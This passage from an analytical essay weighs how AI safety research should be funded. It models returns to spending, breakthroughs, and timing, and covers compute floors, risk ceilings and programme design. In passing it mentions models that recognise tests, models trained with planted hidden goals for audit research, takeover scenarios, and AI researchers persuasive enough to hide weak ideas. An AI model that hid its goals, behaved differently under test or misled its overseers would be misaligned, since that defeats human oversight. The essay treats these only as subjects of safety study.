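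If researchers have spent $1 billion without success, the lowest range is ruled out and the other three share the whole probability, so the next tenfold increase in spending has a 33% chance of success. The odds improve after a failure only because this belief assumes that success will take at most $1 trillion. After $100 billion without success, the formula gives a 100% chance of success by $1 trillion, which is unreasonably confident.

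A Pareto distribution has no upper limit. If its exponent is α, the next tenfold increase in spending always has a 1 − 10^(−α) chance of success, however much researchers have already spent. An exponent of 0.18 gives a chance of about 33% after $1 billion and the same after $100 billion. Cotton-Barratt thinks this distribution suits someone who knows nothing about the scale of the problem, but it is hard to say what the exponent should be.

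Both beliefs assume that a solution exists. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance of this, and that if a solution does exist, its cost is equally likely to fall in any of the same four ranges. The first tenfold increase in spending has a 12.5% chance of finding it. After $1 billion without success, the next tenfold increase has a 14% chance. After $100 billion without success, the next has a 20% chance, but the chance that any solution exists has also fallen from 50% to 20%.

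When a slow method is already known, its cost limits how much a breakthrough can save. For example, three million clean trials at $100 each would cost a developer about $300 million, so a cheaper method would save at most that much for each safety case in which it replaced the trials. When no known method works at any price, as with a model that recognises every test, the value of a breakthrough has no such limit.

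Failure is also hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher who can't tell whether an approach failed because it was wrong or because the problem is hard. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach has a 50% chance of succeeding within a year if the problem is easy, and a 5% chance if it is hard. If the first approach fails for a year, the chance that it is sound drops from 50% to 42%. If nine others then fail for a year each, the chance that the first is sound rises back to 48%, because the problem now looks hard and even a sound approach would probably have failed. The best strategy in the model therefore sometimes involves returning to abandoned approaches, which it never would if the researcher knew how hard the problem was.

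In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt works out what an extra unit of research is worth. If researchers have already spent *z*, and there is a probability *p* that they will succeed by the time they have spent *y*, the next unit adds about

*p* / (*z* ln(*y*/*z*))

to the chance of success. The remaining difficulty enters only through a logarithm. Whether the problem needs up to a hundred times as much work as researchers have done so far or up to ten thousand times changes the answer only by a factor of two. An error in *p* changes it in full proportion. Someone judging a safety programme should therefore worry more about whether a solution exists than about exactly how far away it is.

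### Adding ordinary progress and a large idea

The same logarithmic function can describe the effects of both a bigger budget and a better method. The model below is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs.

Let each tenfold rise in effective spending add *b* percentage points to the chance of success. Effective spending means money multiplied by how much further each dollar goes than it does today. A programme that multiplies spending by *s* adds *b* log₁₀ *s* points. An idea that cuts the cost of progress by a factor *k* makes each dollar do the work of *k* dollars, so finding it is worth *b* log₁₀ *k* points. If the programme raises the chance of finding the idea by *d*, its total expected gain is

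*b* log₁₀ *s* + *d* × *b* log₁₀ *k*.

If *b* = 10, *s* = 10, *k* = 100 and *d* = 0.2, the programme adds 10 points through ordinary progress. The idea would add another 20 points if found, and the programme raises the chance of finding it by 20 percentage points, which adds 4 points on average. The total is 14 points. Ignoring the possible breakthrough would undervalue the programme, but by less than a third.

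The two contributions are equal when *d* is 0.5. That would be hard to achieve, because the programme would have to raise the chance of finding a hundredfold improvement from, say, 10% to 60%. *b* doesn't affect this comparison, since it multiplies both terms. The break-even value of *d* is log *s* divided by log *k*, and the table gives it in percentage points for several sizes of programme and idea.

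| Programme multiplies spending by | Idea cuts cost 10-fold | Idea cuts cost 100-fold | Idea cuts cost 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | Impossible | 100 | 50 |

A breakthrough therefore matters most, relative to ordinary progress, in a modest programme that is good at searching for new ideas. If a programme only doubled spending but still raised the chance of the hundredfold idea by 20 points, it would gain 3 points from ordinary progress and 4 from the idea.

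In this model, a hundredfold cut in cost is worth exactly as much as a hundredfold increase in spending, so slow returns to money are no reason to think the field needs a breakthrough instead. If each tenfold increase in money added only 2 points, a hundredfold cut in cost would add only 4. In either case, researchers who can suddenly afford a hundred times as much work soon finish the easier problems and reach ones that cost a hundred times more.

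### When a cheaper method is worth more than this

This reasoning fails if there is a known cost above which no company would make a safety case. Suppose a case costs $1 billion and companies will pay at most $50 million. Research that halves the cost achieves nothing, because companies still won't pay $500 million. An idea that cuts the cost a hundredfold, to $10 million, gets every company to make the case. Something like this limit probably exists. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, Greenblatt's doubts about security against the most capable states are strongest for companies that won't accept "a crippling tax on productivity".

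But this requires knowing companies' limit. If we know only that the limit is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between $1 million and $10 billion, each tenfold cut in cost within that range makes a safety case 25 percentage points more likely, so returns are logarithmic again.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a threshold that depends on the productivity of research rather than its price. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. This would take 18 months at full speed, so the deadline is 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve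 the risk about 5.8 times. Even with all of a lab's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total.

If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises. At 0.69 times, he finds a policy that can. An idea that raised productivity by only 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7 times his assumption, would therefore make the promises feasible. Under the logarithmic model, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 points. Gan's example shows how much a threshold can matter, but we can't use it to locate the real threshold, because he takes his inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk.

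Heavy-tailed ideas are the other exception. The forum post *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* proves that choosing the best of *n* proposals gives at most logarithmic gains if the tail is thin enough. Let *X* be the quality of one proposal and *M*(*t*) the average of e^(*tX*) for some positive *t*. The exponential of *t* times the expected best quality is at most the average of the largest e^(*tX*), which in turn is at most the sum of all *n* of them, or *nM*(*t*). Taking logarithms,

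expected best quality ≤ (ln *n* + ln *M*(*t*)) / *t*.

With a Pareto tail, *M*(*t*) is infinite and the logarithmic limit no longer applies. But according to the post, returns grow faster than logarithmically only if someone can also reliably tell in advance which proposals are best. That is a serious obstacle for safety cases, because even an excellent method for estimating rare catastrophes is of little use until reviewers can see that it works.

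Evidence from other fields suggests that very heavy tails are possible. *Economic returns of research* calculates that if the value of discoveries follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2/3, the largest discovery typically accounts for about a fifth of the total value, however long the record. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) cites data on university patent royalties, drug profits and returns on start-ups that are compatible with an exponent below 1, though it calls the shape of the extreme tail a delicate statistical problem. These data all measure money, and a patent can earn a fortune because its market is large rather than because the idea is unusually good.

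Even a very heavy tail in cost savings doesn't necessarily invalidate the logarithmic model. Suppose the factor *k* by which an idea cuts costs follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2/3. The average of *k* is infinite, but the average of log₁₀ *k* is only 0.65, so with *b* = 10 finding the idea is worth 6.5 points on average. Heavy tails change the answer when progress grows faster than a logarithm.

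For example, suppose progress grows as the square root of effective spending, and today's level without a breakthrough is one unit. A breakthrough would make spending 100 times as effective, and the chance of finding one is 10% now but would be 30% with ten times the budget. The larger budget alone adds 4.1 units of expected progress, and the better chance of a breakthrough adds another 5.7. In the logarithmic model, the same 20-point rise in that chance added less than half as much as the larger budget did.

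### Breakthroughs already in the record

The value of *b* usually has to be estimated from past data. According to Cotton-Barratt, experience curves already include the effect of breakthroughs, so adding a bonus for future breakthroughs to a measured curve counts them twice.

Suppose a field's record shows 10 points of progress for each tenfold increase in spending, and past increases brought large ideas at the rate in the example, where the idea contributes 0.4 times as much as ordinary progress. About 7.1 of the 10 points then come from ordinary progress and 2.9 from ideas. A new tenfold programme should add 10 points in total, not 14, because adding another 4 points for ideas would count them twice.

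A separate term for ideas makes sense when the estimate of *b* leaves them out. The scaling formula for robust image classifiers omits ideas because it describes what more computation achieves with a fixed training method. The yearly records on the same leaderboard include changes of method, so projecting them forward already allows for ideas of the usual size. A separate term could still make sense for ideas so rare that the record is unlikely to contain one, but the record doesn't help us estimate how likely those are.

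### Average and marginal value

Another easy mistake is to estimate the value of new money by dividing everything a field has achieved by everything it has spent. Suppose safety research has cost $1 billion so far and lowered the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, an average of 2 points per $100 million. If each tenfold increase in total spending lowers the risk by another 10 points, the next $100 million lowers it by 10 × log₁₀ 1.1, or about 0.4 points. The average overstates the value of that new money by a factor of about five.

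The right comparison also has to allow for what other people would do anyway. If a field spends *R* dollars in the year it solves a problem, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/*R* of a year. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that working fusion would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. An extra dollar is then worth

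(1,000 × 0.5) / (5 × ln 100) ≈ $22.

This is a rather attractive marginal value. It counts only the benefit of having fusion earlier, since others would probably have developed it eventually.

Safety research differs from fusion because it may have a deadline. Fusion would be worth about the same whichever year it arrived. If developers need a safety method by a certain date, getting it two years late instead of three helps very little, but getting it just before the date instead of just after could prevent a catastrophe. An estimate for AI safety should therefore focus on how much the extra money raises the chance of success by the deadline, which is what *b* is meant to measure.

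### How spending changes the chance of an idea

The share of a breakthrough's value credited to a programme should be estimated from how the search works. Some people instead credit the programme with the full value, as if nobody could have found the breakthrough without it, which sets *d* to one in the model. Others credit it with nothing because they think funding can't produce genius, which sets *d* to zero.

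Suppose the present field has a 10% chance of finding the hundredfold idea in time. If a tenfold programme makes ten times as many independent attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Then *d* is 0.55, and the idea adds 11 points, slightly more than ordinary progress. If finding the idea is instead a problem of unknown difficulty, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to the chance of solving it, *d* is only 0.1 and the idea adds 2 points. If finding it takes a long sequence of steps that can't be divided among researchers, *d* may be close to zero. The idea's contribution could therefore range from 11 points to almost none, depending on assumptions about the search that no one has tested in AI safety.

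Jones's result about records implies that a tenfold increase in draws has a 90% chance of setting a new record, but the improvement may be small. It would therefore also be a mistake to count every new record as the large idea.

How funders pay may matter as well as how much. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models researchers who choose which question to study and how hard to work on it. More novel questions are harder, though not always more valuable. In this model, funders who want bolder choices have to promise rewards for results, and it helps if they also contribute to researchers' costs. Two programmes of the same size could therefore have quite different values of *d*.

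### Whether the idea arrives in time

An idea that arrives after developers have deployed a dangerous system may be useless. If a new method has only a 50% chance of arriving and winning acceptance in time, the 4 points in the example become 2. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that some AI company leaders forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and that on such short timelines many preparations it describes "may not mature in time".

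But an idea can still be useful if it comes late. Suppose a programme finds the hundredfold method after spending half its budget. Its effective spending is 0.5 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5 times the original budget, so the idea adds 17 points, rather than the 20 it would have added at the start. If the programme finds it with a tenth of the budget left, the idea adds about 10 points, and with a hundredth left, 3. This assumes that researchers can still do useful work with the remaining money before the deadline. A method that needs two years of checking won't help if it is found one year before the deadline.

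### Spending now or waiting for a cheaper method

If a much cheaper method may be coming, perhaps a funder should keep the money until it arrives. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) gives a strong reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Early researchers may work on the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

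Ord also gave reasons to start early. A change of course helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people use their new skills for longer. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that must proceed in stages also needs an early start, though Ord was least certain about this factor. He concluded that people should first focus on building the field and choosing its direction, and leave most of the specific research for later decades.

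That advice relied partly on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so Ord had 25 to 35 years in mind. Waiting is much less attractive if only a few years remain. Ord later added another reason for early work, which he credited to Cotton-Barratt.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, sets out this reason in full. If powerful AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra unit of work makes more difference. He compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The ratio of their values is

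(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (later total work / sooner total work).

The relevance term accounts for Ord's nearsightedness. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed a value for each term. Their median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that late arrival would leave time for ten times as much total work. Multiplying these makes work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work on late arrival. In a second model, where today's work also attracts more work in future, work on late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

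These results depend heavily on the guesses behind them. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, and using the highest gives about 150. The guesses also date from 2015, and forecasts of powerful AI have since moved earlier. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, work on early arrival would be 15 times as valuable.

The same logic applies to a funder waiting for a cheaper method. Suppose the funder has $100 million to give. Developers have a 25% chance of needing a solution early, after others have spent $500 million, and a 75% chance of needing it late, after others have spent $5 billion. With *b* = 10, spending the gift now adds 0.79 points in the early case and 0.09 in the late case, or 0.26 on average. If the funder waits and the need comes early, the gift adds nothing.

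Suppose that in the late case a method that makes research ten times cheaper is certain to appear, halfway through the $5 billion. A gift made after that would go ten times as far, but so would everyone else's money, so the gift would add only 0.16 points in the late case, or 0.12 on average. Spending now is worth less than before, because the cheap research dwarfs it in the late case, but it still adds 0.21 points on average. In this example no cost reduction, however large, would justify waiting unless the chance of an early need were below about 18% or the funder had a cheaper method that others lacked.

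Interest is a weaker reason to wait. Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research this year with investing it and spending it next year. If the real interest rate is 3%, and there is a 50% chance that a thousand times the work done so far would be enough to succeed, a sole funder should keep spending until the total reaches about twice the yearly benefit of a solution. For a method worth $100 billion a year, that is roughly $200 billion. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues for spending more now. It models a single funder who divides money between research and influence to give advanced AI the best chance of going well.

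Gan considers when a lab should do safety research during the 18 months in his model. The lab may stop developing for 12 months at some point and move the computing power from capability research to safety. If the current risk during the pause is *w* per month, the risk still to come is *A*, and research removes a fraction *m* of it per month, a short pause saves about

*mA* − *w*

per month. Early in the period, *A* is large and the current system is fairly safe. Later, most of the remaining risk comes from a system that already exists, and a pause only prolongs it.

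In his main scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Pausing at the start lowers this to 15%, and no later start does better. That remains true if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for the final system, the best start moves to about two months in, but the gain is negligible. Waiting makes a real difference only when both happen. The best start is then nine months in, which lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. So even when a later pause is better, an early one gets most of the benefit.

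*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safety research that takes computing power from customers. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, the lab should do more of this research early, when the knowledge protects against more of the remaining risk and customers lose less by giving up computing power. The conclusion can fail if the productivity of safety research rises fast enough.

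These models assume that knowledge about one system helps to protect the next. That assumption is more plausible for some spending on safety cases than for the rest. A new way to estimate rare failures could lower the cost of every later case, like the lasting improvements that Ord wanted people to make early. Evidence from three million trials of today's model may be out of date within months, so a funder with no decision to make about that model loses little by waiting to pay for the trials. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can know when AI will transform the world, and that people should together plan a portfolio of work that allows for that uncertainty. Such a portfolio could fund the search for new methods now and keep some money for applying those that work.

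## What this means for large safety programmes

Funders have to decide how much to spend in total before they divide it between searching for new methods and using existing ones. Economists have approached this question by asking what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying. Their estimates are far higher than what anyone now spends on AI safety.

### What the spending models assume

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this valuation to work out how much a country should spend. (This is Charles Jones, who modelled ideas as recipes, not the lead author of the forecasts of rare model behaviour.)

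In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction about ten years away. If *s* is the share they spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*.

Here δ is the risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Even Jones's cautious values of 1% for δ, 180 for *V* and 0.01 for η justify spending about 1.8% of GDP a year.

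The full model replaces η with an explicit assumption that spending can remove only part of the risk, and that each year's worth of GDP spent removes a fixed share of the remaining removable risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which by the model's formula lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones varies the inputs at random, the best spending level averages above 8% of GDP, and in most cases it is at least 1%. These results don't count the welfare of future generations.

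Nobody has measured what share of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, so the table applies Jones's formula to several possible shares. It keeps his other inputs at their baseline values.

| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes | Best yearly spending | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | 1% |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 90% | 10.5% of GDP | 0.54% |
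| 99% | 6.9% of GDP | 0.52% |

Below about 15%, it is best to spend nothing. A breakthrough in method could therefore make a programme that isn't worth funding worth a substantial share of national income. A further improvement would reduce the best level of spending, because the cheaper method would soon remove most of the risk that money can remove.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to remove the risk altogether. They compare a future in which advanced AI may kill everyone with one in which it is certainly safe but people give up a fixed share of consumption every year, for ever. When the only danger is immediate extinction with probability *p*, their figures follow

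share given up = 1 − exp(−*p*(ln *C* + *g*/ρ)),

where *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, *g* is the growth rate after AI takes over the economy, and ρ is the discount rate. With a 10% risk, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption. Even with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% in every case they consider, and about 25% with the same growth and discount rates.

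Two assumptions make these figures so large. One, judging by the published results, is that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. With a subsistence level of $500 a year, the smallest figure in the low-risk case falls from about 12% to 6%, which is still a great deal of money.

The more important assumption is that the payment removes all of the risk. Growiec and Prettner calculate what safety is worth, but their model doesn't include how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. If a programme removed only a tenth of the risk in the low-risk case, the planner would pay about 3% of consumption for it instead of 25%. Their conclusion that the world is seriously underinvesting in safety research requires some evidence that more research would reduce the risk.

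One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. At $500,000 per researcher, including equipment, that would pay for 580,000 people, almost a thousand times McAleese's count of technical safety specialists. No field could absorb that many people quickly, and much of the money would have to go on computing power. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

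### A floor for research and a ceiling for risk

Proposals for actual programmes tend to set a share of computing power instead of a share of GDP. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The paper's simplest option is a temporary pause. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. The two most relevant here are a minimum share of computing power for safety research and a maximum level of risk.

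The minimum might be 25% of a company's computing power, with another 70% reserved for serving outside customers. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the proposal would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies could also donate the computing power to outside safety organisations. The AI Futures Project would start the minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent it all on capability research, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

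A programme with a 25% minimum would be large by present standards. Anthropic estimates that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Research uses only part of the company's computing power, so the minimum would at least quadruple safety's share.

Under the ceiling, independent assessors with the same access as employees would judge each company's safety case and estimate its risk for the coming period. The government would forbid each company from exceeding, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, there is a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed through the 18 months from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The assessors in the example think the ceiling could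 reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of the problem.

Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42%, which matches the example. But if the rules slowed development and stretched the period to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total of about 60%. A monthly limit therefore has to be stricter over a longer period to keep the total risk the same. The AI Futures Project expects that even the 1% limit might be extremely difficult to meet, although it is about 14,000 times looser per hour than the aviation standard for catastrophic failures.

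The ceiling would give companies a reason to want cheaper safety cases, because those that could show their risk was low could keep developing AI. It would do less to encourage the research that might produce them. The AI Futures Project admits that such a rule rewards lower near-term risk and may not encourage good long-run alignment research. A company with a month to get below the ceiling will buy more monitoring before it funds a five-year theory project. The research minimum could pay for such projects, so the two rules would work better together than alone.

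Neither rule is in force. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to monitoring and outside audits, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

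### What early spending buys in Gan's model

Gan takes the AI Futures Project's example and asks how a regulator should pay for more safety research during those 18 months. At full speed, the lab gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge *S*, and the monthly chance of catastrophe is

(risk at the current capability + risk of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*).

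Adding 0.69 to *S* therefore halves every later risk. At the lab's ordinary level of safety work, this takes about eight months. More computing power speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns, because half of the ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows only as the square root of the computing power devoted to safety. Doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% makes learning about a fifth faster.

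Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received over the period. If the lab spreads the extra computing power evenly over time, safety's share rises to 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and reduces this to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51%. Capability advances on the same schedule in both cases. The difference comes from timing alone, since early safety knowledge protects against more of the danger and customers lose less when their service is cut early.

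The same early spending cuts *H*, the sum of the monthly risks, by about 48% whether Gan starts from a 25% or a 75% chance of catastrophe. The total chance is 1 − e^(−*H*), so this cut lowers a 75% chance to 51% and a 25% chance to 14%, which is a smaller drop in percentage points.

All these percentages come from a scenario and aren't estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. Because Gan assumes that safety research works, the model can't provide evidence that it does. Gan also assumes that ideas don't get harder to find as knowledge builds up, so the thirtieth month of research reduces risk by the same proportion as the first. That is more optimistic than most of the evidence on returns.

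The AI Futures Project would rather save time for late in the period, when more capable AI systems could help with the research. Gan calculates that the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple over the period before the lab should shift safety work later relative to serving customers. That is quite possible if automated researchers turn out to be good at this work, so the disagreement depends largely on how much they improve.

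Gan also asks what a regulator loses by choosing fixed shares before anyone knows how safety research works. He tries 13 versions of the technology, which differ in how productive research is, how well knowledge carries over to stronger models, and whether safety work also speeds up capability. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, the best fixed choice at this budget comes within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same options. When safety work does advance capability, the loss can reach about six percentage points, because development finishes sooner and costs customers less than expected, so the regulator could have afforded more safety research.

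This differs from Jones's model, where the right amount to spend depends heavily on how well spending works, because Gan's regulator has a fixed budget and decides only how to use it, while Jones's society also decides how large the budget should be. Uncertainty about a breakthrough is therefore a weak reason to delay a programme that is already funded, but a good reason to debate how much funding it should get. Choosing well also doesn't make the outcome safe. In one of Gan's cases, the fixed choice still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe if danger continues after the 18 months.

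### Whether scale buys ideas

None of these models includes the possibility that a field gets worse at recognising new ideas as it grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, found signs of this in about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of all citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to displace old ones.

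Chu and Evans suggest that researchers faced with too many papers rely on well-known work, so promising new ideas don't get enough attention to spread. But citations are an imperfect measure. A stable list of highly cited papers might mean that a field has found its foundations, and larger fields also tend to be older, so age might explain some of the pattern. AI safety researchers published about 5,000 articles a year between 2017 and 2022, which is well below the sizes at which the effect was strongest. The rest of machine learning has reached those sizes, though, and many safety researchers read and publish in the same venues.

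The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing one genome fell 13-fold between September 2001 and October 2007, from about $95 million to $7.1 million, as laboratories refined and automated a method from the 1970s. They then switched to machines that read millions of short fragments at once, and by January 2012 the cost was about $7,700. It had fallen more than 900-fold in four and a quarter years. At the earlier pace, it would have fallen only about sixfold in that time.

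The Human Genome Project used the older sequencing method, and the large fall in cost came after it ended. But the project made the new machines much more useful, because the short fragments they read are far easier to put in order when a complete genome exists for comparison. In 2004 the institute began a separate programme to bring the cost of sequencing a genome down to $1,000. Erika Check Hayden reports in *The $1,000 Genome* (2014) that the programme had awarded $230 million to 97 academic and industrial groups. Private companies also spent heavily, so the programme was only partly responsible for the fall in cost. Still, it shows that a fairly small fund for new methods can be a sensible addition to a large programme that uses old ones.

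The US war on cancer began with the National Cancer Act of 1971, which greatly increased research funding. The biologist Sol Spiegelman warned at the time that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) found that the age-adjusted death rate had risen by about 9% between 1962 and 1982. The rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a third by 2022. The American Cancer Society attributes the fall to less smoking and earlier detection as well as better treatment.

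The funding did produce new ideas, but they took a long time to reach patients. In 1976, researchers showed that a gene that causes cancer in chickens comes from a normal gene in healthy cells. Imatinib, one of the first drugs designed to block the product of a specific cancer gene, won approval in 2001. Medicine could tolerate this 25-year delay because each year's patients could still benefit from what doctors had learned by then. An idea that took that long to apply would be useless to a developer who needs a safety case within five years.

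Anyone with a new DNA sequencing machine could test it on a known piece of DNA, count the errors and calculate the cost, so they could tell within weeks whether it was better. Neither cancer research nor AI safety has such a quick test. If large programmes work best when success is that easy to recognise, a safety programme should spend some of its money on making success easier to recognise. For example, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. A large collection of such models, with many kinds of planted fault, would let researchers compare methods much as engineers compared sequencing machines, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

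### Designing the programme

If nobody knows where the missing idea will come from, a programme should probably fund many independent attempts. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*. Small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited instead of earlier work, while large teams more often extended existing ideas. This is a correlation, and people may form small teams because they already have an unusual idea. The finding is still a reason not to put the whole budget into one large laboratory.

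Many attempts needn't be expensive if the programme funds them in stages. Suppose it gives 100 groups $2 million each, then gives another $40 million to each of the five with the best results. The total is $400 million, compared with $4.2 billion for funding all 100 at full scale. The saving depends on choosing the right five, and experts can be biased against unfamiliar ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers each assessed 15 medical research proposals and gave lower scores to the highly novel ones. A safety programme could partly correct for this by letting a single enthusiastic reviewer approve a small first grant and requiring broader agreement only for the large ones.

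Longer grants may also encourage people to take risks. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people for five years at a time, doesn't tie them to a specific project, and is lenient at the first review. Its researchers published 39% more papers than expected and almost twice as many in the most-cited 1%. They also had more failures, which is consistent with trying bolder ideas. The comparison isn't a randomised trial, and the institute may be good at spotting people about to do their best work. Five years could also be all the time available in AI safety. A programme could still give people long grants and accept that some of the work will finish too late.

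Shared computing power would let groups outside the large companies run experiments on models of realistic size. This would matter most for ideas like mechanistic estimation, where success on small, untrained networks is weak evidence that a method will work on frontier models. But if sharing leads every group to study the same few models with the same tools, their attempts will be less independent, and a method that works only on those models may look better than it is.

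Automated researchers would change these choices, because they could make experiments much cheaper. They have already reduced ten specified failures in AI models, but developing a new framework for safety cases is a different kind of task. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes empirical work, much of which people can check by repeating the experiment or testing the result, from conceptual work, which people often have to judge by argument. AI systems are easiest to train on tasks with a clear measure of success, so they may be weakest where the programme most needs new ideas. They may also be persuasive enough that people can't tell when their ideas are weak.

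This could severely limit the benefit. If a fifth of the work is conceptual and stays as slow as before, making everything else a hundred times faster makes the whole programme only 4.8 times faster. It would then make sense to spend more of the salary budget on people who do or check conceptual work, and leave more of the experiments to AI systems. But conceptual ideas can sometimes produce testable predictions. An AI system that proposed a new way to estimate rare failures could test it on models with planted faults, so reviewers would not have to rely on the argument alone. For work that can't be tested, progress in debate or another method of oversight would help the programme as well as the safety cases it is meant to produce.

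### Safety research that speeds up capability

A large programme could do harm if its results also make AI systems more capable. Training on human feedback began partly as safety research and helped to make chatbots commercially useful. When it models its own proposal, the AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% of computing power to safety would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to capability research. Companies would keep only 5% for capability research under the proposal, so safety work would double the effective amount.

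Publication reduces the incentive to disguise capability research as safety research, but it doesn't stop useful results from spreading. It can also make the research worse, because a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and the findings would then apply less well to its real systems. A programme could respond by favouring work with little commercial use. For example, estimating the chance of a very rare catastrophe probably improves an ordinary product less than making a model more obedient does. Even this research may speed up development indirectly, because a company with a convincing safety case can deploy sooner.

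That benefits a regulator who wants AI deployed as soon as it is safe, but it becomes dangerous if companies treat having a programme as a substitute for a safety case.

### A programme as an excuse

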